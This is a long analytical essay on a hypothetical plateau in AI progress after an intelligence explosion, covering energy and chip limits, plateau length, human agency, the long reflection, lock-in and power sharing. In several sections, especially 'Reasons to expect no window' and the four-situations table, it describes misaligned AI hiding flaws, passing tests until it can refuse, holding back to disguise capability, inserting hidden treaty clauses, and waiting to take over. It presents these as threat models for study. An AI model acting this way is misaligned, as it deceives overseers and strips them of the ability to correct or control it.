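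Energy is the tightest constraint on how fast the wider economy can grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion* measures this constraint by payback time, the time a power source takes to generate the energy used to make it. In an economy that runs on electricity from today's solar panels, power generation has a payback time of 1.6 years, far longer than any other industry the paper lists. That alone would keep the economy from doubling faster than about every 13 months. When the paper includes the needs of every industry, the fastest possible doubling takes about 17 months.

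Solar panels designed to last one year instead of 25 would need much less material. Binder estimates that a system of such panels, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Including the factories and transport needed to build it, he estimates that power generation could double in ten days to a month. But the design uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and the rest of the economy might not grow as fast. Robots and silicon chips have long supply chains, and Binder says their limits are harder to work out from first principles.

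Materials should limit growth less. Growing the economy fourfold by current methods would use up most of the remaining oil, so industry would have to switch to other energy sources. The new solar panels need iodine and caesium, and known reserves of these would run out when power production reached about five times today's level. But seawater contains more iodine, and other panel designs could probably avoid caesium. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little.

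Governments could also refuse permission. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that refusal would delay the explosion without preventing it, since a state that banned the robots would watch its neighbours get rich. This argument is more convincing for ordinary factories than for advanced chips. Davidson and colleagues point out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all play a large part in the chip industry. A few governments acting together could therefore delay better AI hardware for longer than they could delay robots.

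### Whether physical growth would speed up at all

Some researchers expect growth to fade without any explosion. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, makes the case for near-zero growth rates. Silicon transistors are near their physical limits, and nobody knows whether another technology can take over. Vinding also cites the physicist Tom Murphy, who calculated a limit to the growth of energy use. These are good reasons to expect growth to end, but they don't show that it won't speed up first. Energy captured on Earth leaves room for about 17 doublings of chip production, and four or five would be enough to transform the economy. The silicon argument is stronger, because the quickest way off a software plateau is to get better chips out of existing factories.

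The economists Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth very gradually. In their model, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Machines come to do most tasks, but the tasks that people still do become weak links that hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation is advancing.

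Binder replies that workers who lose their old tasks can move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Both accounts agree that human tasks can limit output. They disagree mainly about how soon machines will do nearly everything, which Binder assumes and Jones and Tonetti try to estimate. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

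*The AI Industrial Explosion* lists Carl Shulman among those who expect much more radical growth than most economists do, and its calculations make the most detailed physical case for that view. A looser argument is that fruit-fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply very fast. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this weak evidence on its own, because nobody knows whether the comparison holds for AI. It recommends estimating how long AI would take to develop particular technologies, and cites Binder's solar design as the only public example that comes to mind.

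The case for rapid physical growth is stronger for a plateau above superintelligence than as a general economic forecast, because AI at that level would already have removed most of the weak links in research, design and management. The remaining doubts would be about robots and permission to build. If AI levelled off earlier, while people still did many essential tasks, Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration would be a better guide, and the plateau might last for decades.

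### How to estimate a plateau's length

The estimate requires dates for the start and end of the plateau. A plateau starts when progress from software falls below the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024, when effective compute grew about tenfold a year, and ends when progress driven by hardware rises above that pace. If hardware progress exceeds that pace before software progress falls below it, there is no plateau.

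Growing tenfold a year is demanding for hardware, because it means doubling every 3.6 months. An economy that doubled once a year could not reach that rate just by making more of the same chips. Better chips would help, and so would the new software that extra computing power makes possible. If every gain in computing power allowed an equal gain in software, computing power would need to double only about every seven months.

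The following cases use invented dates, counted from the month when AI takes over all AI research.

| Case | Software falls below the old pace | Hardware rises above it | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Month 24 | Month 18 | None |
| Short gap | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Long gap | Month 12 | About month 127 | 9.6 years |

In the short-gap case, AI takes over chip research in month 6, spends six months designing a better chip and needs another six to refit existing factories, so production starts in month 18. Davidson and colleagues use Nvidia's sales to estimate that making as many AI chips as the world already has would take about a year. If the new chips are nine times as good as the old ones, that year's production raises total computing power tenfold, which matches the old pace. If software gains equal hardware gains, the new chips need to be only 2.2 times as good.

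This recovery might not last. Without more factories or help from software, each year's chips would have to be ten times as good as the last to keep up the pace. Two such generations would use up nearly all the possible improvement in the present kind of chip. AI progress could then level off again until companies had built many more factories or found a new kind of chip.

The overlap case has the same hardware schedule, but the software explosion lasts twice as long. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which software gains six or more orders of magnitude. In their scenario, AI becomes capable enough to shorten the delays in designing and making chips, and hardware starts driving growth before anyone notices a slowdown. The larger the software explosion, the less likely a plateau is to follow it, so a pause is less likely at a very high level of capability.

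In the long-gap case, AI can't get much better chips out of existing factories, so it needs new factories. Robots good enough to build and run them arrive three years after software slows down. Energy production then takes 4.3 years to double and 2.3 years to double again, as in Binder's transition. These three periods add up to 9.6 years. After that, with more efficient production methods, chip output doubles every seven months and software gains match it. Robots and factories would multiply during much of those 9.6 years, so society would change quickly even while AI improved slowly.

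If production methods stayed as they are, the economy would double about every 14 months. With equal gains from software, effective compute would grow only about threefold a year, which is below the tenfold threshold, so by this measure the plateau would never end. Many people wouldn't call threefold growth a plateau. A planner who wants AI to nearly stop improving would need a lower threshold, which would give shorter estimates.

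Ordinary spending on chips could also fill part of the gap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other inputs. At the recent growth rate of about 4.5-fold a year, that would take until about 2031. If software levelled off before then, companies could keep up roughly two-thirds of the old pace, measured in orders of magnitude, without robots. If it levelled off later, they would already have reached those limits.

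The estimated plateau ranges from zero to nearly ten years or more depending on the assumptions, so these cases are not a forecast. It would be most useful to find out how much AI can improve the chips that existing factories make. If the improvement is large, the plateau would be short or absent, but if it is small, further AI progress would depend on building robots, factories and power supplies. Davidson and colleagues note that little strategic thinking has gone into scenarios where strongly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial growth.

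### The final plateau

Growth in hardware would end too. Earth's energy allows about 17 doublings, and capturing all the sun's output would allow about 30 more. An economy would go through all of them in about 47 years at one doubling a year, or about four years at one a month. These figures are not predictions, because nobody has worked out how long AI would need to build collectors around the sun.

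A civilisation that already used all the sun's energy could get more only by reaching other stars. It could expand no faster than light, so the volume of space it had reached would grow at most with the cube of time. At that rate, each doubling would take about 26% as long as the expansion had already lasted. After 1,000 years the next doubling would take about 260 years, and after 10,000 years about 2,600. Vinding considers expansion at the speed of light unlikely, so real growth would probably be slower.

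Reaching more stars would also improve AI less than adding chips on Earth would. Two computers ten light-years apart would need 20 years to exchange a question and an answer, so they couldn't work closely on the same problem. Expansion would therefore add AI systems without making any of them much more capable. More chips, factories and energy could end a software plateau, but there would be no process faster than interstellar expansion to end this one.

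## Judging whether humans could still act during a plateau

A plateau would stop the gap in ability between AI and humans from widening, but it wouldn't close it. If AI levels off far above human ability, ministers who can't check their AI adviser's reasoning when the plateau starts still won't be able to check it when the plateau ends. Slower growth helps people who are trying to keep AI from overtaking them, but in this case AI would have overtaken them before the plateau began.

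How much a superintelligence's greater ability matters depends on whether control requires equal ability. Among humans it often doesn't. Presidents command nuclear physicists, and shareholders employ managers who understand the business far better than they do. But those experts need their salaries, fear prison and work beside colleagues skilled enough to catch them cheating. A superintelligence might have none of these reasons to obey, and people probably couldn't regain control of one that resisted them. They could still control one that let them inspect it, retrain it and switch it off.

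### What two years would mean for an AI

Davidson and Houlden's illustration of an intelligence explosion ends with 30 million AIs that each think at 120 times human speed. During a two-year plateau, each AI would have 240 years of thinking time. While a parliament spent three months on hearings, an AI could spend 30 years considering how to respond. Together, the AIs would do 7.2 billion years of thinking, while the world's population would live through about 16 billion years, including sleep.

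A longer plateau wouldn't improve the ratio, since two more years for people would mean another 240 for each AI. If the AIs worked for people, they could spend that time on recovery and planning. Otherwise, the extra time would mostly benefit the AIs.

The figure of 120 is a guess, but it is lower than the speedups of many orders of magnitude that people sometimes infer from chip clock speeds. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses in the brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why comparing these rates is misleading. A single tick is too short for any useful computation, and on the A100, a chip used for AI, even reading from a small, fast memory takes about 30 ticks. It would be better to compare how long an AI and a person take to finish the same piece of thinking.

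Thinking faster also saves no time while an AI waits for an experiment to finish, a factory to be built or a person to reply. The table shows how much work an AI could finish on one project in two years, depending on what share of the project's time people would spend waiting if they did it themselves.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Overall speed-up | Human-paced work finished in two years |
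|---|---|---|
| None | 120 times | 240 years |
| 1% | 55 times | 110 years |
| 10% | 9.3 times | 19 years |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 2.2 years |

Proving theorems would belong near the top of the table and running drug trials near the bottom. These figures don't limit the AIs' total output, because the AIs could work on many projects at once and might find ways to wait less. But they do show that a little unavoidable waiting removes most of the advantage of thinking quickly. An AI would have to wait for factories if it needed an army of robots to seize power, but it might hardly have to wait at all if stolen money and passwords were enough.

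### Reasons to expect a usable window

Ord told Wiblin (2026) that a superintelligence trained in a data centre might resemble an exceptionally bright new graduate. It would be the best applicant for an entry-level job in politics, finance or journalism, but would lack experience. Apple wouldn't make such a graduate its chief executive, because the job depends on knowing the company's culture and on relationships that take time to build. Learning to run a large company well might take a decade or more of dealing with new situations and living through a business cycle. Ord guesses that a superintelligence might need as little as six months to perform at a senior level in some jobs and as long as 20 years in others.

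AI could shorten the lag if its copies pooled their experience, learned more from each example or practised in simulations. But it can't experience events that haven't happened yet, however many copies it has. Ord's argument is weaker for jobs that the explosion has transformed, because experienced people wouldn't have lived through anything similar either.

With a lag of 20 years, AI would still work at the level of a junior employee when a two-year plateau ended, and governments would still depend on experienced officials. With a lag of six months, it would reach senior level with 18 months of the plateau left. The lag is probably shortest in work that gives quick, clear results, such as programming. Breaking into computer systems also gives quick results, so AI might master skills that help it seize power long before it could run a ministry well. Ord's comparison also implies that AI's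 lead over people in practical ability could grow throughout the plateau, because AI would keep gaining experience even if its intelligence stayed level.

Slow adoption would add another delay. Ord expects a highly intelligent system to take some time to spread through companies after it arrives. While ministries, banks and armies still rely on human staff, those staff can refuse an order or carry on without AI. But the developer can use its own system from the first day. Slow adoption would also delay uses of AI that people need for recovery, such as working out which AI systems run what.

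AI advice could speed up human decisions. Suppose a treaty needs 20 months of analysis and drafting and 10 months of meetings and votes. Those 30 months wouldn't fit into a two-year plateau. An AI working at 120 times human speed could do the analysis and drafting in about five days, which would cut the total to a little over ten months. Even if officials spent another five months checking the drafts, they would have almost nine months of the plateau left to put the treaty into effect.

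In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that advanced AI could improve collective decision-making, but they argue that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems. Some decisions must be made before AI can advise on them. AI advice also saves time only if people have good reason to trust it. For example, an AI could draft a 10,000-page treaty in five days and hide a harmful clause that officials wouldn't find in five months of checking.

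### Reasons to expect no window

A misaligned AI could spend the plateau gathering money, computing power and human allies. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, describes someone who feels safe from a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The army still grows large enough eventually, and testing the general's loyalty before a coup could succeed is a poor guide to what the general will do once it could. An AI's resources could grow in the same way during a plateau, until it was able to take over without having become more intelligent.

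In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book that Bensinger defends, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, imagine an AI called Sable that stops improving at around human level and disempowers humanity anyway. Max Harms, also at MIRI, explains in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that they wanted to show their argument doesn't require rapid self-improvement or vast superintelligence. A story can't show how likely such an outcome is, but it can show why people shouldn't relax just because AI has stopped improving.

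A reader commenting on *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review of the book, points out that Sable considers improving itself but decides to wait because it can't yet be sure that a smarter version would share its goals. A real AI might hold back for the same reason. From the outside, this could look like a technical limit, and people who planned around estimates of when new hardware would restart growth could find that the plateau ended much sooner.

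People could also lose control to other people. Whoever holds the leading system when a plateau begins may already be dominant, but rivals could catch up if they face the same limit. A rival that is six months behind and keeps its pace will catch up six months after the leader's system stops improving. The leader has those six months to choose between sharing its position and using its AI to stop the rival.

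Rivals would also be under pressure to keep competing during a plateau. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, writes that the imminent development of superintelligence is an existential threat to the power of everyone who isn't developing it, including those who see no danger to humanity as a whole. Rivals could compete over chips, factories and military uses of the AI they already had, and this could take up most of the time that people had hoped to spend deliberating.

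Human skills may have decayed by the time AI levels off. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) about a plan for a deliberately slowed AI transition. Even in that plan, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. If most officials and engineers had left their jobs years earlier, few people might know how to run a tax office or a power grid without AI.

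Relearning those skills would take time. Ord notes that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task misses the understanding that would have come from doing it, and that nothing speeds up the mental processing people do during sleep and breaks. The danger of losing skills depends on how long AI takes to reach the plateau. If it took only a few months, the people who used to do the work would still remember how. Ten years would give society more warning, but people would also be more likely to forget their skills.

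The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that people might hand control, voluntarily or involuntarily, to AI that falls well short of wild superintelligence. Humans could then be unable to use a plateau to plan, even if no AI had ever rebelled.

### Whether a slower approach would change the outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the speed of takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, doesn't affect the outcome. Their argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, in the book's online supplement, requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans. Gradual progress can still cross a threshold. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, but only humans have gone to the Moon. Nobody knows how close AI is to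 a similar threshold, so Yudkowsky and Soares want people to act before the danger becomes obvious.

Bensinger compares a slow takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. Harms sees more value in going slowly, because people could learn from AI that isn't yet extremely dangerous, but he still thinks catastrophe is the most likely result. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that humanity has one chance to deflect. Earlier space missions would teach useful lessons, but a miss would still kill everyone. Weaker AI might also give no warning, because an AI that can't take over has little to gain from scheming to.

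In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment (giving AI the goals its developers intend) right on the first critical try. But he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures.

Shlegeris makes a similar point about what he thinks is missing from the book. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But to show that everyone would die no matter when someone built it, Yudkowsky and Soares would also have to show that no change in the meantime could matter. By then, researchers might have worked with powerful AI for years and seen it cause noticeable unintended harm. Shlegeris thinks there are many opportunities to reduce the risk before superintelligence is built, and that most effort should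 go into using them.

Collier argues that without a radical discontinuity, it is very hard to believe doom is certain. She says that if AI improves continuously, people get more than one shot at alignment. Harms replies that practicing on weaker systems gives people more chances at related, probably easier goals, but not at aligning superintelligence itself. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier later conceded that she should have been more careful describing the intelligence explosion, but maintained that the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. They disagree mainly about how well lessons from weaker AI would carry over.

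In a review of the book, quoted at length in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, MacAskill suggests aligning AI in steps. Humans would first align or control AI slightly below human level, then use its help to align the next generation, and continue up to superintelligence. Suppose this takes ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working. The chance that all ten work is about 60%. It rises to about 90% if each step has a 99% chance, and falls to about 35% if each has a 90% chance. These figures assume that a failed step can't be repaired. But while AI is still too weak to take over, people can go back and fix a failed step, and slower progress gives them more time to do so.

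Bensinger doubts that AI would help much with this work. It might be as stumped as the humans, confidently wrong, or unwilling to help because success wouldn't be in its interest. An AI capable enough to solve the problem might also realize that people would use the solution to change its goals.

MacAskill answers that the work might well be insufficient, but nobody can be confident of this when AI could assist and people could gain extra time. He has put the risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on how the risk is defined. His reply is a good argument against near-certain doom, but it doesn't show that the work will succeed. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Reed (2026) that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they would keep working through the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.

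Time before that transition is therefore much more useful than time after it. An extra year lets people find and fix mistakes that could change the outcome while they can still overrule AI, but once AI can overpower them, more time helps only if the AI already accepts correction. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is much easier to defend for a plateau above superintelligence than for a slow approach towards it.

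### Four situations at the start of a plateau

The speed of takeoff also affects who can respond. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define a fast takeoff as taking months, weeks or days, which would leave little time for anyone but the developer, and perhaps its government, to act. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, giving competitors time to catch up and a commercial developer time to license copies of its AI to others. The two think having many actors would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one in the short term, and make the world less vulnerable to a single AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over. But they don't think it's clear that having many actors would be better overall, and a commenter on their post warns of arms races.

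The table sorts cases by the number of actors and whether their AI accepts correction. Each cell shows what would determine how long the window lasts and who would be in control during it.

| | One actor holds the leading AI | Many actors hold comparable AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI accepts correction** | Lasts as long as the actor wants and can keep rivals back; the actor has control | Lasts until one actor restarts growth; the actors share control |
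| **AI doesn't accept correction** | Lasts until the AI can manage without people; human control is temporary | Lasts while the AIs hold one another back; people have little control of their own |

A single actor with AI that accepts correction would find it easiest to make the plateau last. Without a close rival, it could put off building new chips until it had finished deliberating, and its AI advisers could do centuries of thinking for it. But an AI that accepts correction only from its owner gives nobody else any control. Citizens might have real time to plan and act if the owner were an elected government that still obeyed its courts, but under a ruler or company that answered to nobody, they would have it only with the owner's permission. Safeguards could help, such as AI that refused illegal orders, or equally capable advisers for courts and legislatures. They would have to exist before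 the plateau began, because afterwards the owner would have to agree to limit its own power.

When many actors have AI that accepts correction, more people keep some control, but the plateau is harder to prolong because a single actor can end it for everyone by bringing enough new hardware into use. Suppose five actors decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of holding back for two years. The chance that all five hold back is only 33%. If each is 95% likely to hold back, it rises to 77%. The actors would therefore need an agreement within the first few months, and they could use their AI to draft it and look for violations. For humanity, this is probably the most promising of the four situations, because nobody could dictate the result and mistakes would still be reversible.

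If one actor holds an AI that doesn't accept correction, that actor might not realise it. The AI could cooperate for as long as it needed people to run data centres, power stations and chip factories. Humans would keep control until robots or people loyal to the AI could do that work, whether or not AI capability was still on a plateau. At the recent pace of robot production, that could take many years, and people could cut off the AI's power in the meantime. But they would first have to discover the problem and agree to act, while the AI had 120 years to prepare for each year of theirs. A superintelligence would probably prevent them from ever deciding to cut the power. AI that had levelled off near human level would be easier to catch.

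Many AIs that don't accept correction might expose one another's plans, or they might all wait for a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Harms quotes, consider the second possibility, with thousands of superhuman AIs around the world waiting for the day when a change of strategy would succeed militarily. Much depends on whether different AIs share the same flaws. Suppose each of five AIs has a one-in-five chance of rejecting correction. If the chances are independent, all five reject it in about one case in 3,000. If they depend on the same training flaw, all five reject it in one case in five. AI companies use similar methods, so a shared flaw is a serious possibility. A single leading AI that did accept correction would greatly improve the prospects, because people could use it to detect and contain the others. A longer plateau would then help people again.

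People might not know which situation they were in when a plateau began. To find out, they could try retraining the leading AI against its stated preferences, or switch off an important AI-run service for a day and see whether human staff could cope. A failed test would be very informative. A successful one would show that the staff were still competent but would be much weaker evidence about the AI, because a misaligned superintelligence could cooperate with every test until it was safe to refuse. These tests are more useful while AI is still too weak to take over, because people can then act on a bad result.

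## Deciding what to plan for the long run, and what would already be settled

If AI levels off while people still hold power and can still correct their AI, they would have to choose arrangements that could outlast any existing constitution, including how countries share power, what rights AI systems have and who owns the resources of space. The best-known proposal is to put off irreversible choices until humanity has thought much harder about what it wants. But its supporters had in mind a delay of at least centuries. People might also have made some of the most important choices unintentionally before the plateau began.

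### The long reflection

MacAskill described this period, which he calls the long reflection, in two interviews from 2018. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces long passages from both. His main reason for proposing it was the risk of moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and cared about morality, but he defended slavery. People today probably hold some beliefs that are just as bad, and a civilisation that settled other stars now could spread them very widely. MacAskill wanted humanity to cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing, and then work out what is valuable before committing to any one kind of future. He imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million.

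In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) lists other proposals. The shortest is Ord's "centuries (or more)". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord says humanity should reach existential security, then reflect, and only then set out to achieve its potential. Existential security means that the risk of extinction, or of any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is low and stays low. As *What is existential security* explains, even a very small yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe almost certain if it never falls. At a risk of one in 1,000 a year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a 10,000-year reflection. To have a 90% chance, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about one in 95,000.

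Ord wants people to be confident enough about the broad shape of their goal before each step that could settle much of the future, such as redesigning human biology. He doesn't ask them to have a complete moral theory before they act.

MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, because that would close off every other option. He wanted people to make the judgements, or hand them over very gradually, while AI offered arguments and perhaps new experiences to learn from.

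Under that arrangement, fast AI can't shorten the reflection by much. Ten billion people debating for 10,000 years would do 100 trillion years of thinking. Davidson and Houlden's 30 million AIs would do about 1/14,000 of that during a two-year plateau. More AIs could close that gap, but each person would still have only two years to hear the arguments and change their mind.

### Enforcing the wait

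Hanson objects that irreversible change is common. Within a few decades, many small choices in the same direction add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. To prevent this for centuries, countries would need far stronger and more intrusive coordination than they need to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks this would amount to world government. People would also get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the period of reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

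The steps towards a reflection could be irreversible too. Stocker suggests in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that people might later regret them, and doubts that they could undo certain political reforms or the effects of transhumanism, the use of technology to change human nature. The Effective Altruism Forum article *Long reflection* adds that, at every stage, reducing risk conflicts with keeping options open, so it may not make sense to finish one before starting the other.

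Ord answers the charge of world government by saying that existential security probably needs only the minimum of binding international rules that would stop a few countries from endangering everyone. Those rules would be enough if the reflection forbids a short list of actions, such as settling other stars, but not if people must also prevent gradual changes in culture and politics, which are Hanson's main concern. Hanson does accept, though, that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and a plateau of a few years wouldn't require more than that. Enforcement would also be somewhat easier during a plateau, because a country that broke the rules couldn't quickly build much better AI.

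Expiry clauses would partly address Hanson's fear of an endless regime. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years. A minority with a veto could then end the reflection but not prolong it. Such a clause works only if those voting on renewal are free to refuse.

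MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. Lawmakers should be careful with this, because an AI thinking at 120 times human speed would do 19 years' worth of human thinking in about two months.

### Whether reflection would settle anything

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would end up agreeing, even with superintelligent advice. They argue that present agreement is misleading, because nearly everyone values health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. With much better technology, someone who cares only about pleasure might choose unbroken bliss with hardly any desires left. Someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying desires would see little value in that. They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who each go ten metres from the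 same spot are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart.

AI could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, which would remove some disagreements. But many people might accept only advice that fits their religion or ideology, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Philosophy won't easily settle the remaining disagreements either. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't act on them. If there are none, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

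Their answer is for people with different goals to trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. In 2018 MacAskill suggested a simpler scheme in which each of 10 billion people would get an equal share of the universe to trade, perhaps a thousand galaxies each. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* later estimated that humanity could reach only about 10 billion galaxies, which would still give each person one galaxy of around 100 billion stars.

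Trade requires much less agreement than adopting a shared moral theory, so it suits a short plateau better. People would need secure property, enforceable contracts and protection against threats. Without that protection, a group could demand payment for not doing what others most fear. Trade also requires that some people want to do good for its own sake and still have resources to bargain with. MacAskill has estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is only 5–10% of what it could be.

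AI advisers could also steer people's decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. This is encouraging if the AI is honest, but whoever trains a more persuasive system could use it to spread their own values. People who feared this might stop listening to AI altogether and miss good advice. They could instead compare advisers from rival developers and check each one's forecasting record, although a good forecaster could still have bad values. Leaving the final judgement to people protects their authority, but they may still judge badly. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists human flaws that seem hard to fix even with AI assistance, such as too much optimism about partial solutions.

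*The long reflection as the great stagnation* criticises the proposal because of the harm that waiting would do. A delay of 10,000 years is tiny compared with the whole future. MacAskill notes that Earth should stay habitable for at least another half a billion years, and 10,000 years is 0.002% of that. But people alive now could lose everything they have. If governments held back a treatment for ageing because it would let dictators rule forever, billions of people would die before the reflection ended. Far fewer would die because of a two-year delay, and hardly any because of a delay that applied only to settling other stars.

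MacAskill has since moved to a broader goal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes an intermediate state from which society is likely to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a route. The state might include material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. The long reflection is now one of several proposals for such a state.

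This is a better target for a plateau because a government can tell within a few years whether the risk of war has fallen or whether citizens can get independent advice, but it can't tell how much of moral philosophy it has worked out. MacAskill calls his list provisional, though, and some items on it conflict. Stability helps protect good institutions but also makes bad ones harder to remove.

### What a plateau could lock in

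Lock-in happens when an arrangement of power or values becomes very hard to reverse. Past regimes lost control because rulers died, officials changed their minds and children rejected their parents' beliefs. *AGI and lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could remove these causes of change. Institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

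Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could do this. The power would train an AGI to enforce a constitution, make every police and military AI obey that constitution, and store copies of the AGI in several places. It would periodically reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A regime that could design its citizens' preferences wouldn't need to watch them, because they would approve of it from birth.

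None of this requires AI to keep improving. A plateau could even make lock-in easier, since new technology is one of the things that upset established powers, and a ruler could use the plateau to entrench a regime. MacAskill's personal estimate is that about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Most of the variance would remain, but a few decisions could account for much of what disappears.

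One argument for putting off planning for those decisions is that the plans won't matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and that it can make better ones if it is aligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. They see little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon search much faster, and they think technology for reshaping people's preferences will probably arrive late enough for AI to help govern it. The table shows their reasons for not waiting in other cases and what a plateau would change.

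| Reason not to wait | Example | What a plateau would change |
|---|---|---|
| The problem arrives before AI can help | A small group uses AI of intermediate ability to seize a country | Nothing, if the group has already won |
| Early rules set precedents | Today's norms on autonomous weapons affect the size of later drone armies | People could revise the rules, against opposition from those who benefit |
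| Human processes take years | Leaders have to learn the background to decisions they will face | It could provide the time, if it lasts for years |
| Nobody yet knows who will win | Rivals promise to share power | Little, unless the outcome becomes uncertain again |

Precedents can last a long time. By 2025, the last significant agreement about outer space had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. That year, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new ones by around 2027.

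### Sharing power

Rivals have less reason to share power as one of them pulls ahead. Suppose each country values a share of the world's power and resources by its square root, so that the first tenth matters much more than the last. A guaranteed 80% is then worth 0.89 as much as the whole, and a guaranteed 20% is worth 0.45 as much. The stronger country prefers an 80–20 split to a winner-takes-all race if its chance of winning is below 89%, and the weaker one does if its own chance is below 45%. Both gain from the split if the stronger country's chance is between 55% and 89%.

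If that chance rises to 95%, the leader will reject any deal that gives it less than about 90%. The square root is only an assumption, but with any similar preferences, the weaker side's terms get worse as that chance rises. Negotiators should therefore expect the leader's offer to shrink well before the race is over.

If rivals caught up during a plateau, the outcome would be uncertain again, and the leader could once more offer them better terms. The few other countries that the chip industry depends on could also demand a share of power in return for helping to restart growth. Their influence would fade if the leader learned to make everything itself.

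Enforcing the terms would be harder than agreeing on them, because the winner could break its promises. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests a treaty that AGI enforces in both countries. Each side would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI obeyed the treaty, and to do that, researchers would need to understand the inside of AI systems much better than they do now. Until then, a weaker country would be safer relying on assets it controls, such as its own data centres or part of the chip supply chain, than on a promise.

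The same problem arises inside a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that virtually all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to take over the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits. *How to Make the Future Better* lists three routes to an AI-assisted coup: systems loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that nobody can detect, and exclusive access to powerful tools. Governments could reduce the danger by buying military AI from several suppliers and letting more than one branch inspect it.

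### The legal status of digital minds

Companies may build vast numbers of AI systems before anyone knows whether they can suffer. Scientists don't know what makes a being conscious, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect commercial pressure to confuse the question further. Customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, while developers will find it convenient to train AI to deny that it is conscious or to say that it prefers to serve. Both kinds of training make an AI's reports about itself, the most obvious evidence, unreliable. Researchers could then spend much of a plateau studying answers that developers had trained AI to give.

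People who suffered discrimination in the past won rights partly by protesting and organising. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that this may not happen with digital minds, because designers could create minds that never complain. Somebody else would then have to raise the question of their rights, probably against the interests of the companies that own them.

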